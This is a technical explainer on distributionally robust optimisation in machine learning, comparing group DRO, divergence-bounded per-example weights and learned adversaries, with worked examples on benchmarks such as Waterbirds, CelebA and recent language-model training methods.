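# Group weights, free weights and learned adversaries in distributionally robust learning

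## The training game and three ways to restrict the adversary

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a machine learning model for a bad case instead of the average case. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction for an example gets worse. DRO looks for the parameters with the lowest loss on the least favourable distribution in a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set. The idea comes from operations research, and machine learning researchers adopted it because models with excellent average accuracy kept failing on particular parts of the population, such as speakers of a minority dialect or patients from a different hospital.

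One can read DRO as a game between two players. One player sets the model's parameters, and the other, the adversary, reweights the training data to make the model's loss as high as possible. The adversary is a maximisation step inside the training procedure, unrelated to hackers or doctored inputs. The result of training depends mostly on which weights the adversary may use. If it has too little freedom, training reduces to ERM, and if it has too much, no model can do well against it. Researchers disagree about how much freedom to allow and what kind of restriction to use.

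### How a good average hides a failing group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, an image dataset that isolates the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds appear on land backgrounds. Bird type and background together define four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

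They trained a ResNet-50, a standard pre-trained image network, on this data by ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the group where it did worst. Random guessing would give 50%. The lowest test accuracy of any group is called the *worst-group accuracy*, or robust accuracy in some papers.

Averaging explains a good part of this. Average loss weights each group's loss by the group's share of the data, and the 56 images make up 1.2% of the data. A model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still score 98.8% on the training set. The other reason is that, according to *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), networks trained by stochastic gradient descent tend towards simple features that sort most of the data correctly. The background is such a feature. It is easier to learn than the shape of a bill, and on its own it gives the right answer for 95%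 of the training images.

However, the network in this experiment classified all its training images correctly, including the 56. It had fitted them in some way that did not carry over to new waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues applied a much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters, so that the network could no longer fit everything, ERM did poorly on the small group in training too. Its training accuracy was 97.6% on average but 35.7% on the worst group, and its accuracy on the worst test group was 21.3%. So a model trained by ERM can fail a small group either by never fitting it or by fitting it without learning anything general from it, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the other.

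### From distributions to weights

Write $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ with label $y$, and $p$ for the distribution of the training data. ERM minimises the expected loss under $p$. DRO puts an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ in the place of the single distribution $p$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ L(\theta,q)$$

where $L(\theta,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's expected loss on examples drawn from $q$.

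For any fixed model, the inner maximum is at least as large as the expected loss under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$. A low worst-case loss therefore guarantees a low expected loss after training if the new data come from a distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, but not otherwise. When $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $p$, the objective reduces to ERM.

Many methods share this objective. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library with 14 versions of it. In some of these, such as the ones that use the Wasserstein distance, the adversary may alter the examples themselves. In the three approaches discussed here, the adversary can change only how much each example counts.

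To see this in the formula, multiply and divide by $p$ inside the expectation, as Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, do:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\,r(x,y)\,\ell_\theta(x,y)$$

The function $r = q/p$ is the *weight function*. An example with $r = 1$ counts as much as in ordinary training, one with $r = 2$ counts double, and one with $r = 0$ is ignored. We can use the training examples instead of sampling from $q$, and the adversary only has to choose $r$.

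This step requires $q$ to be *absolutely continuous* with respect to $p$, which means that $q$ gives positive probability to a set of examples only if $p$ does too. Where $p$ is zero and $q$ is not, the ratio would require division by zero, and there would be no training example to put the weight on. For example, reweighting Waterbirds cannot produce a picture of a bird in a desert. These methods can therefore prepare a model for a change in the proportions of its training data, but they offer no guarantee for inputs unlike anything in that data.

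The weights must also average 1 over the training data, because $\mathbb{E}_p\,r$ is the total probability of $q$. Without this requirement, the adversary could give every example a weight of ten, which would multiply the loss by ten without shifting emphasis between examples. With it, the adversary can raise the weight of some examples only by lowering the weight of others. For example, to put all the weight on the 56 waterbirds on land, the adversary gives each of them the weight $4795/56 \approx 85.6$ and every other image the weight 0, so the average over the 4,795 images is still 1.

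### Three restrictions on the weights

**One weight per group.** In group DRO somebody has divided the training data into groups beforehand and attached a group label to each example. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the training data and $q_g$ the share that the adversary gives it. Then

$$r(x,y)=\frac{q_g}{p_g}\ \text{ for every example in group } g,\qquad q_g\ge 0,\qquad \sum_g q_g=1$$

With four groups, the adversary has three free numbers to set, however many images there are. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the inner maximum is then just the expected loss of the worst group, because the weighted loss is an average of the group losses and an average cannot exceed its largest member. During training, their algorithm gradually shifts the shares $q_g$ towards the groups with high loss.

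**A free weight for each example, within a bound.** Non-parametric DRO needs no groups. Any weight function is allowed as long as the reweighted distribution stays close enough to the training distribution:

$$r\ge 0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_p\,r=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}_p\,\varphi(r)\le\kappa$$

Here $\varphi$ is a convex function with $\varphi(1)=0$, so that leaving all weights at 1 costs nothing, and $\kappa$ is the adversary's budget. The choice of $\varphi$ gives different measures of distance, or *divergences*:

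- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has $\varphi(r)=r\log r$.
- The chi-squared divergence has $\varphi(r)=\tfrac12(r-1)^2$, as Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it. Liu and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so a budget of 1 in the former convention is a budget of 2 in the latter.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is an extreme case, in which $\varphi$ is 0 up to $r=1/\alpha$ and infinite beyond. The bound then reduces to a cap: no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$.

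CVaR caps the weight the adversary can give each example. To maximize the loss, the adversary gives this maximum weight to the examples with the highest losses, in order, until the total weight runs out, which happens after a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. CVaR is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. It is ERM at $\alpha=1$ and the loss on the single worst example at $\alpha=1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

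If the adversary puts equal weight on some fraction $\alpha$ of the data and none on the rest, the KL divergence is $\log(1/\alpha)$, the chi-squared divergence is $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$, and the largest weight is $1/\alpha$. For the 56 waterbirds on land, these values are about 4.45, 42.3 and 85.6. Halving the fraction adds only 0.69 to the KL divergence but roughly doubles the chi-squared divergence, so a chi-squared bound limits concentration on very few examples much more strongly than a KL bound does. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021), in *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the KL formula to interpret a bound: $\log 10$ lets the adversary put equal weight on any tenth of the data and none on the rest.

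A divergence depends only on how large the weights are and how often each size occurs, so swapping the weights of two training images leaves it unchanged, whatever the images show. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* observes, in terms of sets, that the budget limits how much probability the adversary can move but not which examples receive it. In practice, the worst-case weights follow the losses, with the highest weights on the examples that the model gets most wrong.

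**Weights from a trained model.** A parametric adversary computes the weight of an example from the example itself, with a second model whose parameters are $\psi$:

$$r_\psi(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_\psi(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{f_\psi(x,y)}}$$

The model's output $f_\psi(x,y)$ can be any real number. The exponential makes each weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights average 1. The adversary now adjusts $\psi$, so it cannot change one image's weight without also changing the weights of images the model treats as similar. RP-DRO, from the 2022 paper by Michel and colleagues, uses this form. P-DRO, from their 2021 paper, models the distribution $q$ and computes the weights from it. Both methods also keep the KL divergence small, so the adversary is restricted by both the model's form and the divergence limit.

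These formulas are closely related. If $f_\psi$ has one free parameter per group and nothing else, it gives group DRO (with weights of exactly zero only as a limit), and if it has one per training example, it gives the free-weight adversary. A learned adversary can fall anywhere between the two, depending on which inputs the second model receives, how large it is and how long it trains. Making the adversary parametric therefore doesn't guarantee much of a restriction, since a sufficiently large network could in principle reproduce the free weights almost exactly.

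### What an uncertainty set has to satisfy

Michel and colleagues argue that for the game to be useful, the uncertainty set must contain the distributions that the model will face, and some model must perform well on every distribution in the set. Michel and colleagues had already warned in 2021 that a set that is too small misses the test distributions of interest, and that one that is too large may include distributions on which no model can perform well.

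Group DRO can fail when its groups do not cover the shift that occurs after deployment. If the groups in the training data record the background but the lighting changes, the uncertainty set contains no relevant distribution and its guarantee does not apply. The groups defined before training have to match, or at least overlap with, the ones that matter after deployment.

Free weights have trouble meeting the other demand, as label noise shows. Suppose a random tenth of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong. The adversary gives each mislabelled example the weight 5 and every other example the weight 5/9, which keeps the average at 1. Half of the reweighted data then has a wrong label, and since the errors are random, nothing in the input helps to predict them. Even a model that had learned the task perfectly would be wrong half the time on this distribution, and no model can do better.

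This move also has a small KL divergence, about 0.51. Raising the 56 waterbirds on land to half of the total weight would require a divergence of about 1.54, three times as much, because the group is much rarer than the noise. So, at least at this level of noise, any KL limit large enough to allow the useful shift also allows the useless one.

The example failed because the reweighting changed the relation between inputs and labels. Michel and colleagues therefore say that the second demand often requires a set made up only of *covariate shifts*, which change how common each input is but keep the distribution of the label for a given input, $q(y\mid x)$, at its training value $p(y\mid x)$. A divergence bound on the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ does not enforce this, and strictly speaking, neither do group weights when the groups depend on the label. However, the group adversary must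 give correctly and incorrectly labeled examples in a group the same weight, so it cannot single out individual errors.

### The datasets

Most of the experimental evidence comes from a few datasets, each with a group on which ERM does badly. In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half the images of each bird type have a water background and half have a land background. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to get enough examples of the rare groups, and they report average accuracy with the groups weighted by their training proportions. They warn that choosing hyper-parameters by worst-group accuracy would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data, as it would be in a typical application.

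CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond from dark hair, and the groups combine hair colour with gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. The correlation between hair colour and gender occurs naturally in the photographs. In the same experiments as above, an ERM model had 94.8% average accuracy on CelebA and 41.1% on the worst group.

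CivilComments is a text benchmark with 16 predefined groups, in which the model must decide whether a comment is toxic. The ERM baseline in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reached 92.3% accuracy on average and 57.2% on the worst group.

BiasedSST is the most artificial of the five. Michel and colleagues took film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the task is to tell positive from negative, and added the token "so," to the beginning of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones. The four groups combine sentiment with the presence of the token. Positive reviews that begin with "so," make up only 2.5% of the training data, and negative reviews without it are about as rare. (The main text of the 2022 paper on RP-DRO has the labels the wrong way round and ties the token to positive reviews. The examples in its appendix match the original construction.)

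A classifier that used only this token would score 95% on average and 0% on the two rare groups. The ERM model in the 2021 paper scored 95.1% and 2.2%, so it had apparently learned little else. This makes BiasedSST a very clean test of whether a method can stop a model from relying on a shortcut, but it may be a poor guide to how often shortcuts are this dominant in real data.

FDCL18 consists of about 100,000 tweets, labelled as normal (54%), abusive (27%), spam (14%) or hateful (5%). Its 16 groups combine these labels with four varieties of English: White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other. The group labels are uncertain because a dialect classifier assigned the varieties automatically, although earlier work found that its output correlates highly with self-reported race. Some groups are so small that Michel and colleagues merge all those with fewer than 100 test examples into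 one before computing worst-group accuracy. The "worst group" may therefore be a mixture of several small groups, and a model's accuracy on the mixture could rise while its accuracy on one of them stays low.

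## The case for groups fixed in advance

If somebody divides the data into groups before training starts, that person decides which failures the adversary can exploit. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the model's expected loss on group $g$, and let $m$ be the number of groups. The objective of group DRO is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

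where $\Delta_m$ is the set of all non-negative weights $q_1,\dots,q_m$ that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is an average of the group losses, so the adversary can do no better than to put all its weight on the worst group.

However, training tends to make several groups tie for the worst. For example, a model with one parameter $\theta$ might have losses of $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$ on two groups. Its worst-case loss is lowest at $\theta=\tfrac12$, where both losses are $\tfrac14$. An adversary that always put all its weight on the worse group would push $\theta$ towards 0, then towards 1, then back again. With a weight of one half on each group, ordinary minimisation goes straight to $\theta=\tfrac12$. So a practical algorithm has to find good weights as well as good parameters, even though the objective depends only on the worst group's loss.

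### One step of the algorithm

An early algorithm by Oren, Sagawa, Hashimoto and Liang picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings and replaced the pick with a gradual change in the weights. One step of their algorithm goes as follows:

1. Draw a group $g$, with equal chances for all groups, and then draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
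2. Multiply the weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell_\theta(x,y))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and leave the other weights alone.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, scaled by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta_\theta\, q_g\nabla\ell_\theta(x,y)$.

The second and third operations together form an *exponentiated gradient* update. In practice the algorithm works on small batches, so several groups can change weight at once, each according to its mean loss in the batch.

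Suppose there are two groups with equal starting weights, mean losses of 0.27 and 1.0, and a step size of 1. The multipliers are $e^{0.27}\approx1.31$ and $e^{1}\approx2.72$. The weights before normalisation are about 0.65 and 1.36, and dividing by their sum gives 0.33 and 0.67. If the losses did not change, a second update would give 0.19 and 0.81, and after ten updates the harder group would have more than 99.9% of the weight. In real training the losses do change, because the model now takes larger steps on the harder group and its loss should fall. Only the gap between the losses matters, so adding the same amount to both would not change the new weights.

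All this adds very little computation, because nearly all the work goes into computing the loss and its gradient. Sagawa and colleagues measured a running time within 5% of that of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

A simpler remedy would be to give every group the same fixed total weight, but this may not lead to the group DRO solution. For convex problems, where any local minimum is also a global one, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting leads to that solution. But finding that weighting means solving the DRO problem first, and equal weights are only a guess at it. Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. They construct a case with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points. In one of their experiments, on a dataset of sentence pairs, equal weights also did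 slightly worse than ERM on the worst group.

### What the designer gains

The best argument for predefined groups is that they let people specify what they are worried about. Somebody who knows that a diagnostic model might rely on the make of the scanner can form groups from scanner and diagnosis. A divergence bound can't incorporate this knowledge, because it ignores what the examples show. Group labels are also needed only during training, so nobody has to collect them from the finished model's users.

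Predefined groups also allow large shifts without allowing arbitrary ones. The group adversary may put all its weight on the 56 waterbirds on land, which a divergence bound would permit only with a very large radius. But the adversary controls only three free numbers, so it cannot single out the examples that the model gets wrong. Tuning a single radius could not reproduce this restriction, because it comes from knowledge about the task.

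Then there are the guarantees. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the models from $T$ steps has an expected worst-group loss within

$$2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log m)}{T}}$$

of the best possible, where the three constants bound the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The error falls with the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many. The factor $m$ in front is more troublesome. Doubling the number of groups more than quadruples the steps needed for the same bound.

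Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, reduce this cost by changing how the algorithm samples. Their algorithm draws the group according to the adversary's current weights, so it looks at hard groups more often, and it divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that group to keep the estimate unbiased. The method comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the outcome of the option chosen. Its error bound is of order

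$$\sqrt{\frac{G^2D^2+M^2\,m\log m}{T}}$$

where $G$ limits the gradients, $D$ is the diameter of the parameter set and $M$ is the range of the loss. The number of groups now appears inside the root. They also prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case error of a smaller order than $\sqrt{(G^2D^2+M^2m)/T}$, so at most a logarithmic factor is left to gain.

Their experiments used linear models. On census data with six groups defined by race and gender, the new algorithms converged faster than the one by Sagawa and colleagues, and on artificial data with 10, 50 and 100 groups the advantage grew with the number of groups. These results do not automatically carry over to neural networks, whose loss is not convex. They also concern only optimisation, and a low worst-group loss on the training data does not guarantee a low one on new data, especially for networks large enough to fit every training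 example.

### Where fixed groups fall short

The first difficulty is getting the labels. Somebody has to annotate every training example, and the law sometimes limits collecting the information needed to do so. In the United States, for instance, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking credit applicants about race or sex, with exceptions such as home mortgages. The designer also has to know about a failure before training to have a label for it.

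Even when group labels exist, the guarantee covers only the groups as defined and mixtures of them. A subgroup within one of these groups gets a weaker guarantee. If it makes up a share $\beta$ of group $g$ and losses cannot be negative, its loss is at most $L_g/\beta$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss. This bound is twice the group's loss for a subgroup that is half of the group, but twenty times the group's loss for one that is 5% of it, so it guarantees little for small subgroups.

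Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu named this problem *fairness gerrymandering* in 2018, after the drawing of electoral districts to suit a party. Their argument concerned fairness constraints, such as equal false-positive rates, but it applies to group losses as well. Suppose a model is wrong about 40% of young men and 40% of older women, and never wrong about older men or young women. If all four sets of people are the same size, the error rate is 20% for men, women, the young and the old alike. An adversary that weights these four groups can't raise the weighted error by changing the weights. Treating each combination of attributes as a group would expose the failure, but ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 combinations, many of them with few examples or none.

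The effect of choosing the wrong groups depends on how far they are from the groups of interest. One experiment by Sagawa and colleagues is encouraging, although it replaced the gender label with a very good proxy. They trained on CelebA using a label for lipstick, which closely tracks gender in celebrity photographs, and four largely unrelated labels, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Combined with hair colour, these made 64 groups. The model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the right labels and 37.8% for ERM.

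The results are worse when a group itself changes. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) altered CelebA so that no blond man wears glasses in the training or validation images and all of them do in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, even though the group labels were exact. Glasses have no bearing on hair colour, so a model that had learned to recognise blond men in general should have lost little accuracy.

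Mislabelled examples cause a different problem. When the group adversary raises a group's weight, it also raises the weight of that group's wrong labels. If one group has more label noise than the others, the noise can make it the worst group. Suppose a fifth of the labels in one group are wrong at random in a two-class task. Even a model that predicted the true probabilities would have a log loss of about 0.50 on that group, so the worst-group loss can't go below that. The adversary then keeps its weight on the noisy group even when that group's loss can't be reduced further, and the objective treats a loss of 0.05 on a clean group the same as a loss of 0.45.

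Capping the weights can limit the damage. Soma and colleagues consider capping each group's weight at $1/(pm)$, so that the model minimises the average loss over the worst fraction $p$ of the groups. With 16 groups and $p=\tfrac14$, a hopeless group can get at most a quarter of the weight. The cap works only if the fraction of such groups is small compared with $p$, and it also reduces the protection for a group that is hard for a legitimate reason.

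Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove one of the few guarantees that allow for both arbitrary label noise inside the groups and a non-convex loss. Their model is a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a function such as one that sets negative values to zero. Under assumptions about the inputs, their algorithm finds parameters whose squared distance from those of the best robust neuron is at most a constant times that neuron's loss on its worst group, plus a small error. The guarantee is therefore loose when the noise is heavy, because even the best neuron then has a high loss. This is partly unavoidable, since no polynomial-time algorithm can match the best neuron's loss in this setting, even with one group. A single neuron is also much simpler than the networks that people train with group DRO.

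### Groups found by a model

Because group labels are expensive to collect, some researchers have let a model find the groups. In 2019 Oren and colleagues had no natural group labels for the text they used to train language models, so they ran a topic model, which infers topics from the words that occur together, and trained against the worst mixture of topics within a limit. When they trained on news and Yelp reviews together and tested on reviews alone, their method's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 5.5 points lower than that of ordinary training. In 2020 Sohoni and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier, clustered its internal representations within each class and used the clusters as groups.

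If a few examples do have group labels, a predictor can extend them to the rest. In PG-DRO, a method by Ghosal and Li that Shen and colleagues build on, the predictor gives example $i$ a probability $\gamma_{ig}$ of belonging to group $g$. The group's loss is then a weighted average over all the examples:

$$L_g=\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i\gamma_{ig}}$$

An uncertain example thus counts partly towards several groups. The adversary otherwise works as before.

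AGRO, by Paranjape and colleagues, redraws the groups while the classifier trains. A second model repeatedly reassigns examples to raise the classifier's loss on the groups. This responds to the gerrymandering objection, because no partition stays fixed long enough to keep concealing a failure. On the altered CelebA, however, Shen and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 22.1% for AGRO, against 25.0% for ERM and 66.7% for PG-DRO. The test is hard, and AGRO's developers did not run it, but the result suggests that redrawing the groups to raise the loss does not guarantee useful ones.

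Letting a model draw the groups has two drawbacks unrelated to accuracy. Nobody has stated which failures matter, and the adversary's freedom depends on how flexible the grouping model is, up to free weights if every example has its own cluster.

### Groups in language-model training

Work on language models has applied group DRO to new kinds of groups. DoReMi, which Xie and colleagues published in 2023, treats the sources of the training text, such as web pages, books and code, as groups. It runs group DRO on a small model and uses the resulting weights to set the mixture of text for a much larger one. To stop the adversary from giving text more weight merely because it is hard to predict, DoReMi counts only the amount by which the loss on each source exceeds a reference model's. A year later, group-robust preference optimisation, by Ramesh and colleagues, applied the worst-group objective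 to fine-tuning on human preferences, where the groups are sets of people who want different answers.

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model answers a mathematical problem several times and learns from the correct answers. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group the problems by how difficult the model currently finds them. They track how often at least one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, and sort the problems by this rate into bins of width 0.1. A problem changes bins only when its rate passes the boundary by a margin, which keeps it from switching back and forth. For each bin $b$, they keep a smoothed average of its loss, $S_b$, and multiply the learning signal of its problems by $e^{\eta S_b}$, with limits on $S_b$ and on the multiplier.

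They tested this on Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, training on about 14,000 problems. The baseline was GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem. Compared with GRPO, the share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. Their headline gains of 9% to 13% are relative, and equal 5 to 7 percentage points. The results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may inflate every method's results somewhat. In a separate test on the MATH benchmark, the worst group's single-attempt accuracy was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based version of group DRO and 39.6% with the smoothed scores.

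It is less clear that the method works by training on the worst group. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a problem from the reward of each answer. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero, and stays zero however large the weight. So the reweighting has no effect on problems that the model never solves. The most weight went to bins where at least one of eight attempts succeeded roughly 60% to 90% of the time, not to the hardest bins. Panaganti and colleagues call this the reasoning frontier. Concentrating on it may well be a good idea, but it looks more like a curriculum than like protection for the worst-off group. A second method in the same paper leaves the weights unchanged and gives some bins more attempts per problem, with the average fixed at four. It did about equally well, with 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%.

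In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) keep the groups fixed and change the update. Their task is to label what patients and clinicians are doing in secure messages, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The groups are nine such categories, some very rare. They object that the exponentiated update never brings a group's weight to zero, that it reacts to noise in small batches, and that it can raise one group's weight only by lowering another's. Their method smooths each group's loss over time and divides it by the average over the groups in the batch. It then replaces the exponential with a rule that sets a group's weight to exactly zero below a threshold.

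The two groups from the earlier example show the difference. Their mean loss is 0.635, so their relative losses are 0.43 and 1.57. The simplest version of the rule (with its parameter $\alpha$ set to 2) adds these to the old weights, giving 0.93 and 2.07, and then subtracts the number that makes the positive remainders sum to 1, here about 1.07. The easier group's weight falls to 0 and the harder group's rises to 1 in a single step rather than gradually. Using these weights directly in the loss would be a drastic change. Fodeh and colleagues instead turn them into limited multipliers that raise the weights of hard groups and leave easy ones at their normal weight. Strictly speaking, this is no longer the minimax objective, since the weights needn't average 1.

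Averaged over Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the method scored 1.08 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning and 2.20 points higher than standard group DRO on label F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 100. The three smaller models did worse with standard group DRO than with ordinary fine-tuning. The method's average validation loss across groups was 21.3% lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning, a much larger change than in F1, so much of the improvement probably lies in how confident the models are rather than in which labels they choose. The training set had only 448 messages from one health system, so a one-point difference in F1 is weak evidence of a real improvement.

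### Tuning the adversary on held-out groups

All these methods have settings that somebody must choose, in particular how far the weights may move. Shen and colleagues write this as a penalty on the distance from equal weights:

$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)-\frac{\tau}{2}\sum_g\Big(q_g-\frac1m\Big)^2$$

Setting $\tau=0$ gives group DRO, and as $\tau$ grows the weights move closer to equal. With group losses of 0.27 and 1.0, $\tau=1$ gives weights of about 0.14 and 0.86, and any $\tau$ up to 0.73 puts all the weight on the harder group. Practitioners usually train a model for each of several values of $\tau$ and keep the one with the best validation result.

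Their alternative is *bilevel* optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem trains the last layer of the network against the adversary on the training groups. The outer problem adjusts $\tau$ and the rest of the network by gradient steps to lower the worst group's loss on the validation data. It can also adjust a radius for each group, which limits how far an inner adversary may distort the network's representation of an example. This inner adversary is meant to handle changes inside a group, like the glasses.

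On the altered CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 59.2% for group DRO, 72.4% for an earlier method with hand-tuned radii, and 82.8% for the bilevel version. Most of the gain does not depend on learning the radii. The bilevel method reached 77.0% with all radii at zero and 82.5% with a radius chosen by grid search, and the difference between 82.5% and 82.8% is too small to detect with three runs. The comparison with group DRO is somewhat unequal, because the bilevel method trains most of the network on the group-labelled validation data, while ordinary group DRO uses that data only to choose settings. On an altered CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.8% to 59.5%, but average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.5%.

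The same procedure can work without group labels on most of the training data if the outer problem also adjusts PG-DRO's group predictor. With group labels for a small sample of the validation data (15% for CelebA and 3% for CivilComments), worst-group accuracy was 76.7% on CelebA and 68.2% on CivilComments, the latter higher than with full labels. The predictor only has to divide the training data in a way that helps the classifier on the labelled validation groups, even if that division doesn't match the true groups. The designer therefore specifies the groups through a few hundred or a few thousand validation examples instead of the whole training set.

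## The case for free weights within a divergence bound

Non-parametric DRO drops the groups, and the designer sets only the budget $\kappa$. For a fixed model, the adversary's problem has a short, exact solution, even though there is one weight per example rather than one per group.

### The worst-case weights

Once the model is fixed, the loss of each example is just a number $\ell$. Under a KL bound the adversary maximises $\mathbb{E}_p\,r\ell$ subject to $\mathbb{E}_p\,r=1$ and $\mathbb{E}_p\,r\log r\le\kappa$. Lagrange multipliers turn the two constraints into penalties, $\mu$ for the average and $\gamma$ for the divergence, which leaves the adversary to maximise

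$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[\,r\ell-\gamma\,r\log r-\mu\,r\,\big]$$

Each example contributes its own term, so one can maximise the terms separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $\ell-\gamma(\log r+1)-\mu=0$, so $r$ is proportional to $e^{\ell/\gamma}$. The weights must average 1, and this determines the constant:

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac{e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\gamma}}{\mathbb{E}_p\,e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\gamma}}$$

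The multiplier $\gamma$ acts as a temperature. When it is high, the weights are nearly equal, and as it falls, they concentrate on the largest losses. The bound determines $\gamma$, because the divergence of these weights must equal $\kappa$. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) find $\gamma$ by binary search.

Suppose a tenth of the examples are hard, with a loss of 2, and the rest are easy, with a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.29. At $\gamma=1$, the hard examples get a weight of about 4.26 and the easy ones 0.64, which gives a KL divergence of 0.36 and raises the expected loss to 0.91. At $\gamma=0.5$, the weights are 8.32 and 0.19, the divergence is 1.48 and the expected loss is 1.68. With a divergence bound of $\log 10\approx2.30$, the adversary can put all the weight on the hard examples, and a larger bound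 doesn't raise the expected loss any further.

For CVaR the worst-case weights are the ones already described, $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and 0 on everything else. CVaR also has a second form, which is a minimum over a threshold $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_t\Big\{\,t+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_p\max(\ell-t,0)\Big\}$$

The best $t$ is the smallest loss in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. In the example with $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth contains all the hard examples and an equal number of easy ones, so CVaR is 1.05. The formula gives the same value at $t=0.1$. The chi-squared bound gives an intermediate weighting, in which the weight is 0 below a threshold $t$ and proportional to $\ell-t$ above it.

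These formulas depend on an example only through its loss. Hu and colleagues prove this for divergence bounds in general. If two examples have the same loss but different weights, replacing both weights with their average leaves the objective unchanged and, because $\varphi$ is convex, cannot increase the divergence. If the example with the lower loss has the higher weight, swapping the two weights raises the objective. There is therefore always a worst-case solution in which the weight is a non-decreasing function of the loss. For example, an image of a waterbird on land and an image with a wrong label get the same weight if their losses are equal.

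### Guarantees for groups that nobody has named

Since the adversary needs only the losses, the method works where nobody has group labels or knows which groups to worry about. It still gives a guarantee for groups. Take any subpopulation $A$ that makes up a share $\beta\ge\alpha$ of the data. The weights $1/\beta$ on $A$ and 0 elsewhere respect the cap, so the adversary could have chosen them, and the maximum is at least as high as what they give:

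$$L_A(\theta)\le\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)\qquad\text{for every } A \text{ with share }\beta\ge\alpha$$

This covers all such subpopulations, including ones that no list of attributes would describe. A KL budget $\kappa$ likewise covers every subpopulation with a share of at least $e^{-\kappa}$.

This bound accounts for failures that gerrymandering would otherwise hide. The earlier model was wrong about 40% of young men and 40% of older women. With $\alpha=\tfrac14$ and a loss of 1 for each error, the adversary selects a worst quarter of the data in which four fifths of the cases are errors, so CVaR is 0.8. It is high even though nobody defined groups by both age and gender. But it is also twice the true error rate of 0.4 in each group, because the worst quarter combines errors from both groups and isn't itself a group of people. The bound is tight when everybody in the worst group has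 about the same loss, and loose when losses vary a lot within groups.

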